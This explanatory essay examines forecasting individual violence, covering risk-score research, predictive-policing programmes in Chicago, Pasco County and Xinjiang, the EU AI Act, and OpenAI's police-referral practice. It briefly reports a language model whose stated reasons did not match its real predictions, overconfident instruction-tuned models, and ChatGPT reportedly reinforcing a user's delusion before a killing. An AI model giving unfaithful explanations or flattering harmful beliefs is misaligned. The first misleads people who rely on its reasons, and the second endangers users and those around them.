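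Even so, five out of six people at the top of the list came to no such harm. The 83 who did made up 2 per cent of the city's 4,244 victims, and a third of all victims had too little recent contact with the police to receive a score. Heller and colleagues calculate that this accuracy would justify spending up to $190,900 a person on a service that halved the risk. They recommend using the predictions for social services and warn against using them for law enforcement.

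The Chicago researchers chose to predict victims because nobody can properly check a prediction about shooters. In the early 2010s, Chicago police made an arrest in fewer than a tenth of non-fatal shootings. A model trained on arrests partly learns whom the police arrest, and its errors can't be seen because most offenders never appear in the data. Predictions about murder are easier to check because murders are usually discovered and police solve a larger share of them. But the Chicago results are about victims, so they cannot show how well anyone could predict what Daniel will do to another person.

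### More data or better algorithms?

A large contest tested whether clever methods could make up for limited information. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of American children from birth. The teams predicted six outcomes, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The data contained thousands of variables, yet the best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark that used four. None of the outcomes was a violent act, but some were much more common than violence, which should have made them easier to predict.

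Language models can use information that does not fit in a table. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven of them the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked for each prisoner's risk of rearrest. GPT-5, a model from 2025, predicted rearrest better than a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 variables, although nobody had trained GPT-5 for the task. With only 113 cases, the size of its advantage is uncertain. Laqueur and Copus also found that the reasons GPT-5 gave did not reliably explain its predictions. Daniel would find it very hard to contest a forecast if the stated reasons were not the real ones.

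Two other papers help explain where the improvement comes from. In *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025), researchers used AI to measure features of the messages that people in a low-security correctional facility exchanged. Those measures predicted who would reoffend much better than the few standard variables available. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), researchers gave a language model the same table of facts about criminal defendants that an ordinary statistical model already had. They hoped the language model's general knowledge of crime would help, but its predictions added nothing.

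So far, language models seem to help when they are given new information about the person. A system with Daniel's messages would probably forecast his behaviour better than one with only his criminal record, which is empty. But that improvement would require watching him closely before he had given anyone a reason to.

Models with good average accuracy can also disagree a great deal about individuals. Prison staff in Catalonia must assess the risk of reoffending before they release anyone for good, and they use a tool called RisCanvi. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines what happens when several models fit such data about equally well. Castillo (2026), whose team did the research, explains that these models can rate the same prisoner differently, and suggests assuming the lower risk when they do. If two forecasters with identical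 track records disagreed about Daniel, nobody could tell from their records which one to believe.

The usual tests of language models do not show whether their probabilities can be trusted. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out in *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores* that most benchmarks ask questions with a known right answer, so they cannot test how well a model expresses uncertainty about an outcome that the available facts do not settle. When the researchers tested this directly, they found that models tuned to follow instructions tended to be overconfident.

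Prisons and courts mostly use older methods. A review, *Man and machine* (2026), found that advanced machine learning was still rare in real assessments of criminal risk. Michigan planned to start testing a new system for classifying prisoners on 1 December 2026, and officials expected it to predict violence about 30 per cent more accurately. But Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that the state did not explain how it calculated the figure. It could mean, for example, that positive predictive value would rise from 10 to 13 per cent.

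### Checking forecasts that somebody acted on

Stopping Daniel would hide whether the forecast about him was right. Suppose a system flags 100 people in a year, the police stop all of them, and none of them kills anyone. The record would look the same whether 90 of them would have killed or only five. But any killer whom the system failed to flag would be in the news. Its operators would see their misses but not their false alarms, so they would learn only reasons to flag more people. Steadman described a similar pressure on psychiatrists, who confined many harmless patients because the public and legislators did not want them to release the few dangerous ones.

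UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) describes an earlier study by Laqueur and Copus, who used an algorithm to estimate prisoners' risk and concluded that a parole board may have kept low-risk people in prison while releasing high-risk ones. This may well be true, but it depends on the assumption that the people still in prison would have behaved like released prisoners with similar records, since nobody could observe what they would have done outside. The assumption fails if board members noticed something at the hearing that the records left out.

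The missing evidence sometimes comes from chance. The Baxstrom ruling provided some because it moved patients regardless of what their psychiatrists thought. Courts that assign cases to judges at random provide it on a smaller scale. Suppose a strict judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and eight of them commit new crimes. A lenient judge releases 90 of a similar 100, and 12 of them commit new crimes. This suggests that about four of the ten extra people released, or 40 per cent, would reoffend. The calculation works only if the two judges would rank defendants in much the same order. It also can't estimate the risk posed by the ten defendants whom neither judge would release, who are the most like Daniel.

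The most direct check is to withhold the intervention at random. Heller and colleagues first built their model to find men for READI Chicago, an experimental programme that offered jobs and therapy to a randomly chosen group of the men referred to it. The other men's outcomes showed what happened without the offer. Withholding the offer was fairly easy to defend, because the programme did not have room for everyone and a lottery is a fair way to allocate scarce places.

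A superintelligence that could easily help everyone could not cite limited resources as a reason to leave some cases alone. To confirm that its forecasts of a 90 per cent chance of a killing were accurate to within about six percentage points, an evaluator would need roughly 100 cases in which nobody intervened. If the forecasts were good, about 90 people would die during the test. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that, especially a benevolent system that already treated its forecasts as reliable.

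An evaluator could test the system without letting anyone be killed by giving it only the records that existed before some past date and asking it to predict who would go on to kill. But the system's training data may include later news reports of those killings. Old records also contain much less about each person than the system would have today.

An evaluator could score the system on forecasts of events that nobody needs to prevent, such as whether Daniel will ring his sister on Wednesday. The system could make millions of these forecasts, and good calibration on them would be evidence in its favour. It would be weaker evidence about killings, which are far rarer and which people may commit in states of mind they seldom otherwise enter. The evaluator could also assign different mild measures at random, talking to some people and removing guns from others. That would show which measure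 worked better without leaving anyone unprotected, but not how many people would have killed without intervention.

Police sometimes arrive too late to intervene, and judges sometimes refuse an order. Recording what the person then did would add a little more evidence, and someone should do it, although these cases would be few and would not be a random sample.

All this evidence might justify a good deal of confidence in the forecaster, but only by extrapolation. A figure such as 90 per cent would be less reliable the further a forecast was from anything an evaluator had tested.

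### Forecasts that change the outcome

Researchers in machine learning call a prediction performative when it influences the thing it predicts. Suppose the system publishes a plain forecast, *p*, that Daniel will kill on Friday. Let *f*(*p*) be the actual chance that he does so once people have seen and responded to that number. The published forecast is accurate only if

*p* = *f*(*p*).

There may be no forecast that stays accurate once the police act on it. Suppose Daniel has a 90 per cent chance of killing if nobody intervenes and a 5 per cent chance without his gun, and the police take the gun whenever the forecast is 50 per cent or higher. If the system publishes a forecast of 50 per cent or more, the police take the gun and the true chance falls to 5 per cent. If it publishes a lower forecast, they leave the gun and the true chance is 90 per cent, so any forecast it publishes will be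 wrong.

A more gradual response removes the contradiction. If the police take the gun with probability *p*, then *f*(*p*) = 0.90 − 0.85*p*, and a forecast of about 49 per cent is accurate. But that forecast, like any plain forecast, is a poor guide to whether to step in. A conditional forecast avoids both problems by specifying the response in advance.

Performative effects can also corrupt a system's training. If the police disarm most of the men with high scores, few of those men will kill. If engineers then retrain the system on that year's data without recording who lost a gun, it will give similar men low scores. The police will stop visiting them, and the killings will resume. The Chicago model has a mild version of this problem, since Heller and colleagues predict risk under the usual amount of policing and social services, rather than the risk without any.

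Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. If officers question Daniel and his employer hears about it, he may lose his job and blame his former partner, which could make the predicted harm more likely.

The performative effect is strongest when the person a forecast concerns learns of it. Suppose the world is completely deterministic, and a system that knows everything about Daniel must tell him on Monday whether he will kill someone on Friday. Daniel always does the opposite of what anyone predicts, so either answer would be wrong. It seems that even a perfect predictor cannot predict him, although everything he does is determined. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

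The puzzle does not depend on free will. An engineer could wire a lamp to turn off when someone presses a button marked "on" and to turn on when someone presses "off". Any prediction entered on the buttons would be wrong, but someone who knew the wiring could write down the correct prediction and keep it private. In the same way, a predictor could know what a person will do even if telling that person would make the prediction false. So neither Daniel's ability to defy a forecast nor the accuracy of a secret one shows whether he is free in any deep sense.

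Most people are less likely than the lamp to do the opposite of what was predicted. If Daniel were told that he was likely to kill someone, he might be horrified, or he might shrug. A good forecaster could estimate the effect of telling him, just as it estimates the effect of taking his gun.

### What more intelligence could not remove

A better forecaster would remove some of the uncertainty about Daniel, but some might remain however good the forecaster became. After the Fragile Families contest, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the models had predicted so badly. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), divides prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises because an algorithm has not found the best way to use its data, and better methods or more examples can reduce it. Irreducible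 error remains even when the algorithm makes the best possible use of its data. If two men have identical records and only one kills, no algorithm that works from those records can tell them apart. In an interview with Nautilus, Lundberg gave the example of a parent who dies after the researchers have collected their data.

"Irreducible" is slightly misleading here. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to treating the boundary between reducible and irreducible error as fixed, because error that is irreducible with one set of information may be reducible with another. For example, the two men's messages might distinguish them even though their criminal records could not. A superintelligence's intelligence would reduce learning error, but it would need more information to reduce the rest. In practice, that means more surveillance of Daniel and of anyone who might affect him.

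Even unlimited knowledge might not remove all uncertainty. In 1814 the mathematician Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces acting on it. But standard quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for some events, and nobody knows how often such events change a human decision. Even in a deterministic world, small differences can grow quickly. Daniel may meet an old friend on Thursday only because one of them misses a bus, and a forecaster would need to know a great deal about the traffic to predict on Monday that they would meet.

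Waiting removes some of this uncertainty, even if the forecaster is no more intelligent. Suppose that the forecast of 90 per cent depends mainly on whether Daniel meets that friend. There is a nine in ten chance that he doesn't, in which case the probability of a killing rises to 99 per cent by Thursday night. If he does, it falls to 9 per cent. The Monday forecast is perfectly calibrated, since 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90. Better analysis on Monday would not improve it, but anyone who waited until Thursday night would know much more. A different forecaster might also report 90 per cent on Monday, but only because it had not looked closely enough at evidence it already held. Nobody could tell these cases apart from the number alone, so anyone thinking of acting on it should ask whether the remaining 10 per cent reflects events still to come or evidence the forecaster has not examined closely.

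## What happened when police forces acted on predictions about people?

Police forces in several countries have acted on forecasts about particular people. Most of the forecasts were weak, but much of the harm came from what officers did with the lists of names, and better accuracy would not have prevented it. Other forces have sent patrols to places where software forecast crime. These patrols slightly burden everyone on the street, while a list of names concentrates the burden on the people listed and often their families.

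### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people it considered at high risk of gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this first version of the list for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Predictions put into practice*. The list came from a simple model, different from the one Heller and colleagues built. For each person, the model counted how many people arrested alongside them had later died by homicide, and how many such victims were one step further away, having been arrested with someone who had been arrested with that person. A high count meant a high predicted risk of being a victim, and the model did not predict who would shoot someone.

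Headquarters left the response to the commanders and gave them almost no guidance. In most districts, officers simply contacted people on the list more often. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of those presentations. When senior officers gave advice, it included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer, although the model had identified them as likely victims.

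The researchers compared people on the list with others who had similar records and risk scores but were not on it. Being on the list made no measurable difference to someone's chance of dying or suffering a gunshot wound over the next year. But the police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest a person on the list for a shooting. That ratio is very uncertain because it comes from only nine arrests of people on the list and five in the comparison group. The department said that officers had looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, within a year the police were using a list of likely victims to find suspects. The list also predicted victims poorly, since it included only three of the 405 people who died by homicide in that time.

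The police contested RAND's conclusion that the pilot had not reduced gun violence, according to Upturn (2017), a group that studies how institutions use technology. By then they had moved to a much larger system. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a score in July 2018. Anyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest was for a non-violent misdemeanour, while a gunshot victim with no arrest record did not. The later models used factors such as age, weapons arrests and past gunshot injuries, and counted arrests that never led to a conviction. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019.

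Every officer could look up the scores. From March 2015 officers also mentioned them in arrest reports, and the scores reached the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors, but senior police staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access. Some officers misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander estimated that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, when the department had confirmed gang membership for only 16 per cent. A high score could lead to a warning visit, and anyone who had been visited could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Police also used the scores to pick people for targeted busts, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. The department shut the system down in November 2019.

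### Home visits in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, pursued the people on its list much harder. Chris Nocco, who became sheriff in 2011, wanted deputies to prevent crimes, mainly burglary and theft. McGrory and Bedi investigated his programme for the Tampa Bay Times in *Targeted* (2020). The office scored people on their criminal records. Each arrest added points, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. Being a suspect also added points. Appearing in five or more police reports raised the score further, even for a witness or a victim. Every three months a computer produced a pool of candidates, and analysts chose about 100 "prolific offenders" from it.

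Deputies then went to these people's homes, often repeatedly. They made more than 12,500 checks in about five years, and the programme covered almost 1,000 people, at least a tenth of them under 18. One was Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old who had been arrested for stealing motorised bicycles. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months, although they acknowledged more than once that he was staying out of trouble. The sheriff's office said he belonged to a gang, which he and his mother denied.

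If a family would not cooperate, deputies looked for other violations. They fined one teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping chickens. They arrested another boy's father when he refused to make his son and a friend come outside. A former deputy described the order as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." Some of the former staff who spoke to the newspaper were suing the sheriff, which is a reason for caution, but internal records support their account. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes an email in which a deputy said the goal was "to get them to move away or go to prison". Wilson writes for the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represented four residents in a lawsuit.

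One of those four residents had been on the list herself, and the other three were parents of people on it. In *Taylor v. Nocco* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found nothing unconstitutional in the written policy. The court left a trial to decide whether deputies had violated the residents' rights in practice. The two sides also disputed whether the office had properly told the residents about the list, and the court did not decide whether the office had a duty to tell them.

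The residents and the sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the residents received $105,000, and the sheriff promised not to resume a similar programme of repeated visits without suspicion. The agreement states that some visits went beyond the ordinary licence to knock on a stranger's door, and that some interfered with family life. The sheriff "denies liability" in the agreement, and no court ruled on whether the programme violated the Constitution, though Wilson understandably calls these statements an admission that it did. Afterwards, the sheriff's office told Reason that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe" (*Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit*, 2024). It had already started a new list of "focused offenders" in January 2023, which used no objective scoring.

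### Flags for detention in Xinjiang

A far larger programme operated in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China that is home to the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data on residents and flags people for investigation. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a security company reverse-engineered the app that officials used to communicate with the platform. The platform recorded details such as people's height, car colour, phone location and electricity use. It flagged people for using unusually large amounts of electricity or leaving their home area without permission. The app also listed 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious and treated avoiding the front door as a warning sign.

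Many of the rules were crude. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the app flagged the driver for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may also have used more sophisticated methods. The system generated lists of people for officials to consider detaining, and the people they detained had no right to a lawyer.

The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that, according to a leaked bulletin from June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in about a week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training centres" and put another 706 in criminal detention, locking up about two-thirds of those flagged. The Chinese government dismissed the leaked documents as "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, the consortium of journalists that published them. It said the centres provided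 vocational training and existed to prevent terrorism.

The government faced a real threat, since attackers had killed people in Beijing and in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, in 2013 and 2014. But Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the flagged behaviours had no clear connection to terrorism. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. No public evidence shows how many of the people they detained would have harmed anyone.

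### Newer projects in Britain and the United States

In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch disclosed that Britain's Ministry of Justice had been working on a "homicide prediction project", later renamed. The ministry combined its own records with police data on more than 100,000 people to see whether this would improve forecasts of who would kill. The data-sharing agreement listed markers for mental health, addiction and self-harm. Statewatch concluded that the data covered people with no convictions, including victims of domestic abuse. The ministry replied that it used data only on convicted people and that the project was purely research. If that is right, no officer has acted on a score, so there are no results to measure. The dispute over whose records were used still matters, because people may be slower to report abuse or ask for help if the record could later count against them.

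The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol was using number-plate cameras, some of them far from any border, and an algorithm that flagged drivers whose routes looked suspicious. Agents tipped off local police, who stopped the drivers for something minor, such as speeding. According to reports in 2026, a US border agency also feeds financial records to the units that select drivers for stops. A driver who thinks the stop was about speeding has no reason to challenge the forecast behind it. Outsiders can't judge the forecasts either without figures for how often police stop a driver and find nothing.

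### The defenders' case

Police have always watched people they expect to cause trouble, and a formula may be fairer than an officer's hunch. In the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, the office argues that its system used only criminal history. McGrory and Bedi, who were very critical of the programme, did not find that it disproportionately targeted people by race.

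The office also credited the programme with a 35.6 per cent fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019. This is weak evidence that the programme worked, because property crime fell at similar rates in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby. The office replied that many of those forces followed the same philosophy, but four of them told the newspaper they did not use algorithms to choose priority offenders.

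Saunders and colleagues cite the criminologist Michael Tonry, who argued that prediction is less troubling in policing than elsewhere in criminal justice, because police must ration their time somehow and a judge will review the case before anyone is punished. This argument applies to an arrest that goes to trial, but not to most of what happened in Pasco County, because judges don't review police visits to people's homes.

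The more persuasive argument is that police can use forecasts to direct help as well as surveillance. Chicago police used the scores partly to decide whom to put in touch with social services, and the county sheriff used them for a voluntary programme on anger and conflict for people in custody. Even the Pasco office ran a separate, federally funded programme that offered treatment and other services to adults with at least two recent arrests for violent or drug crimes. In *An Assessment of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office's Focused Deterrence Strategy*, Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn (2022) found no sign that being on the programme's lists led to more arrests or stops. Nearly three-quarters of the people listed had no arrests or stops during the period studied.

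Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn also found that people had less police contact while they were on these lists than at other times, and suggest that the programme may have deterred crime. They call this preliminary. Another possible explanation is that the office chose people because of recent arrests, and people chosen during a bad period will often have fewer arrests afterwards anyway. The programme had also barely started when the pandemic interrupted it, and the county had few services to offer. The programme does show that a list need not lead to harassment, even in an office that had used another list to harass people.

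### What better forecasts would fix

Some of these failures came from bad data. Chicago's records included crimes dated after the supposed offender's death, and its scores were more than two years out of date. A more careful department could have fixed both problems.

Bias in arrest records is harder to remove. Suppose 100 men in each of two neighbourhoods carry illegal guns. The police search people often in the first neighbourhood and catch 40 of these men, but they rarely search people in the second and catch only ten. A model trained on those arrests will rate men in the first neighbourhood as four times as risky, although the true risk is the same. If the police then use the model's scores to decide whom to search, next year's arrests will seem to confirm the scores. Leaving race out of the data does not help if the neighbourhoods differ by race, because the arrest counts already reflect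 the difference in policing.

To predict violence rather than arrests, a model would need evidence that does not depend on where the police looked, such as hospital records or victim surveys. A superintelligence might be able to estimate how much each arrest reflects policing rather than behaviour, which would be an improvement.

Other failures would remain however accurate the forecasts became. Chicago offers some evidence of this, because its scores spread to arrest reports and outside agencies over the same years that its model seems to have improved a great deal. In the pilot, 6.8 per cent of the people on the list were shooting victims or were arrested for a shooting within a year. The developers of a later version reported that 29 per cent of its top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Better forecasts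 may even spread the scores further, since more people will want to use a score they trust.

The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* series found that the Pasco sheriff's office had access to child-welfare records and to pupils' grades and attendance, which the school district tracked for its own purposes. The office kept a list of "at risk" pupils. In the Washington Examiner's *Florida sheriff keeps 'secret list' of potentially criminal students based on grades*, a spokesperson says the list covered risks such as truancy, self-harm and victimisation, as well as crime. But according to the Tampa Bay Times, the office's manual does not mention those other risks and describes the aim in five places as finding children likely to become criminals.

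People also need to know they are on a list before they can challenge it. The Pasco office told some families informally, but it held no hearings. Southern Legal Counsel, which sued for documents about the programme, reports that a Florida appeals court found the office had broken state law by withholding them. An accurate forecaster would make fewer mistakes, but the people affected would still need a way to correct the ones it made. If Daniel had sold his gun on Sunday and the system had missed the sale, a single conversation could have corrected the error.

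Accurate forecasts would not have protected the families either. Correctly predicting that a teenager will steal a car does not justify fining his mother for keeping chickens. Deputies did such things partly because supervisors pressed them to make more checks. In Xinjiang, better forecasts might have made things worse, because the authorities treated ordinary religious and private behaviour as a danger and would have found more of it.

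### The European ban

The European Union has banned some predictions of this kind. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act has prohibited the sale or use of AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on "assessing their personality traits and characteristics". Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

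The reach of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". According to the European Commission's guidance, published in February 2025, the Act bans police from, for example, predicting terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It generally does not ban forecasts about places, or systems that also take account of real evidence about a particular crime. The ban can also apply to private companies that assess people on behalf of the police, but usually not to a company that profiles its customers for ordinary business reasons. It covers only predictions of the risk that someone will commit an offence, so it might not have applied to Chicago's first list, which predicted victims.

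Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine public bodies, including the police, who are the most likely users. By late 2025 no regulator had announced a penalty under this clause, and several governments had missed the August deadline for appointing authorities to enforce the Act.

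The ban applies even to accurate forecasts. A European police force would break the law if it used a superintelligence to predict Daniel's crime purely from his habits, moods and relationships, because nothing yet links him to a crime. If he had threatened his former partner, the police could use the same system to help assess the threat.

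## What do AI companies do when a chat suggests a user will hurt someone?

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, so an AI company may learn of a threat before the police or the intended victim does. It must then decide whether to tell anyone. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described how it decides. In one case, it decided not to tell the police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting.

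### OpenAI's procedure

The first response comes in the chat itself. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that would help someone plan violence, and to direct people in distress towards help. The remaining steps happen outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets them out:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. These include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists.
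2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on.
3. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user, closes their other accounts and tries to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. If a case suggests serious harm outside the chat, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
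5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

The word "imminent" may come from the law. American law on stored communications lets a provider voluntarily give a customer's messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. The statute might not cover chatbots, but a cautious company would probably act as if it did.

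OpenAI announced milder measures in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to their child's if it deactivates the child's account over violence.

Banning a user has limited use. It stops him from planning an attack with ChatGPT, but it doesn't take away any gun he has, and it ends the conversation in which he was revealing what he thought.

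None of this would affect Daniel on Monday, because he has said nothing to anyone, including ChatGPT. If he typed on Tuesday that he wanted his former partner dead, a reviewer would have some conduct to consider. Duff might accept that as a reason to trust him less. But people also write such things when they are angry or working on a novel.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of someone who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral to the police, but OpenAI only banned the account. The company's vice-president of global policy later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that OpenAI had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

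On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, two at home and six at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. After police released the user's name, OpenAI found that the user had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI gave that account to the police.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary wrote to them on 26 February that the company had already made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. She wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under the revised criteria. In April the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that OpenAI's description of its safety procedure, published a few days later, did not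 mention Tumbler Ridge.

O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so it probably began before the shooting. If OpenAI had then reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old criteria, it might have referred this one in time. She did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed them.

It is hard to know how much a referral would have achieved. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and about two years before the shooting they had taken guns from it, which the owner later got back. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to remove any guns again, or it might have led only to another visit that had no effect.

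OpenAI's revised criteria still require an "imminent" risk, yet the killings came about eight months after the ban. Either OpenAI now reads "imminent" loosely, or the conversations in June 2025 suggested a more urgent danger than there was. Nobody outside the company knows how many other accounts looked equally worrying that summer but belonged to people who have hurt no one. Without that number, people may conclude too readily from one terrible case that the old threshold was too high.

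### The lawsuits

Families of the victims sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). OpenAI pointed to improvements it had made in response. Other families have sued over harm involving their children, which they blame partly on conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI disputes their allegations.

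Accusing an AI company of encouraging an attacker is more serious than accusing it of failing to call the police, because encouragement helps to cause the harm. Futurism describes a man who regarded ChatGPT as his best friend and believed that his elderly mother was spying on him and trying to poison him. ChatGPT reportedly reinforced this belief, and he killed her and then himself.

If a chatbot is making someone more dangerous, the company can reduce the risk by changing how the chatbot responds. This restrains nobody and needs no forecast about any particular user. The chatbot's influence also complicates the conditional forecast, which assumes that the forecaster does nothing. A chatbot that talks to Daniel every day is already affecting what he will do, whether or not the company means to intervene.

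### What more than 200 referrals can show

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI linked to two news reports to support this claim.

One of them concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, this is a serious omission, because the replies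 could show whether he was role-playing or whether ChatGPT had encouraged him.

The other report concerned a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. This appears to be the case of a man OpenAI reported to the FBI after he told ChatGPT he would kill a former girlfriend. It is the closest real case to Daniel's, although this man, unlike Daniel, said what he meant to do. Cyberstalking also concerns past conduct, so a court can convict or acquit him without deciding whether he would have killed her.

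Two cases out of more than 200 are too few to judge the rest by. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not reveal how many referrals led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The company also did not say how many conversations its staff had reviewed or how many referrals were mistaken.

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts reviewed | 2,000 | 200,000 |
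| Users referred to police | 200 | 200 |
| Referred users who would have attacked someone | 150 | 5 |
| Users reviewed but not referred who later attacked someone | 5 | 100 |

Both companies could truthfully announce 200 referrals and link to two alarming arrests. But three-quarters of Company A's referrals would be correct, while Company B would have sent police to 195 harmless people and missed 100 dangerous ones. Attacks are so rare that even a careful reviewer could well get Company B's results.

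Nobody can fill in the third row exactly, because after a successful intervention there is no way to know what the person would have done. The police could still tell OpenAI what they found after each referral, such as a weapon, a written plan or a teenager writing a horror story. OpenAI could also check whether people who commit serious attacks had accounts that it reviewed but did not refer, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

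OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for referrals over violence. Child abuse images are easier to report accurately because a reviewer can look at the image, which is itself evidence of a crime, while a referral over violence usually rests on a prediction.

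OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company has not committed to publishing how many accounts it reviews or how many mistakes it makes.

### Therapists and the duty to protect

Courts faced a similar problem with therapists half a century ago. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar, thought he seemed rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October he killed her.

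Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court ruled that their case could proceed. It held that when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps, depending on the case. The majority knew that therapists predict violence badly, but judged that the lives saved would justify some unnecessary warnings.

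California's courts and legislature later narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if the county released him. The county released him, and he killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The court held that officials had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened any identifiable child. Since 1985, a therapist in California has been liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

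These limits would exclude many of the cases that worry the public most. A user who fantasises about shooting strangers at a school has no identifiable victim in this sense. OpenAI's revised criteria go further than California law requires of therapists, because they allow a referral even when the user hasn't named a target.

OpenAI's published procedure is narrower in another way, because it ends with the police and has no step for warning the person in danger. In 1969, Tarasoff didn't know about the threat to her even though the police did. There are practical reasons for leaving out a warning. The company may not know who the person is or how to reach her, and a mistaken warning could ruin the user's reputation with someone he knows. But a company that could identify Daniel's former partner and told only the police would be relying on them to do better than the campus police did in 1969.

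It is doubtful that the *Tarasoff* duty applies to AI companies. American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from each other, and the *Tarasoff* court made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with a patient. A therapist examines the patient in person and can ask questions, while an AI company's reviewer reads a transcript by someone they have never met. But some users tell ChatGPT far more than they would tell a therapist, and OpenAI chose to build a product that invites this.

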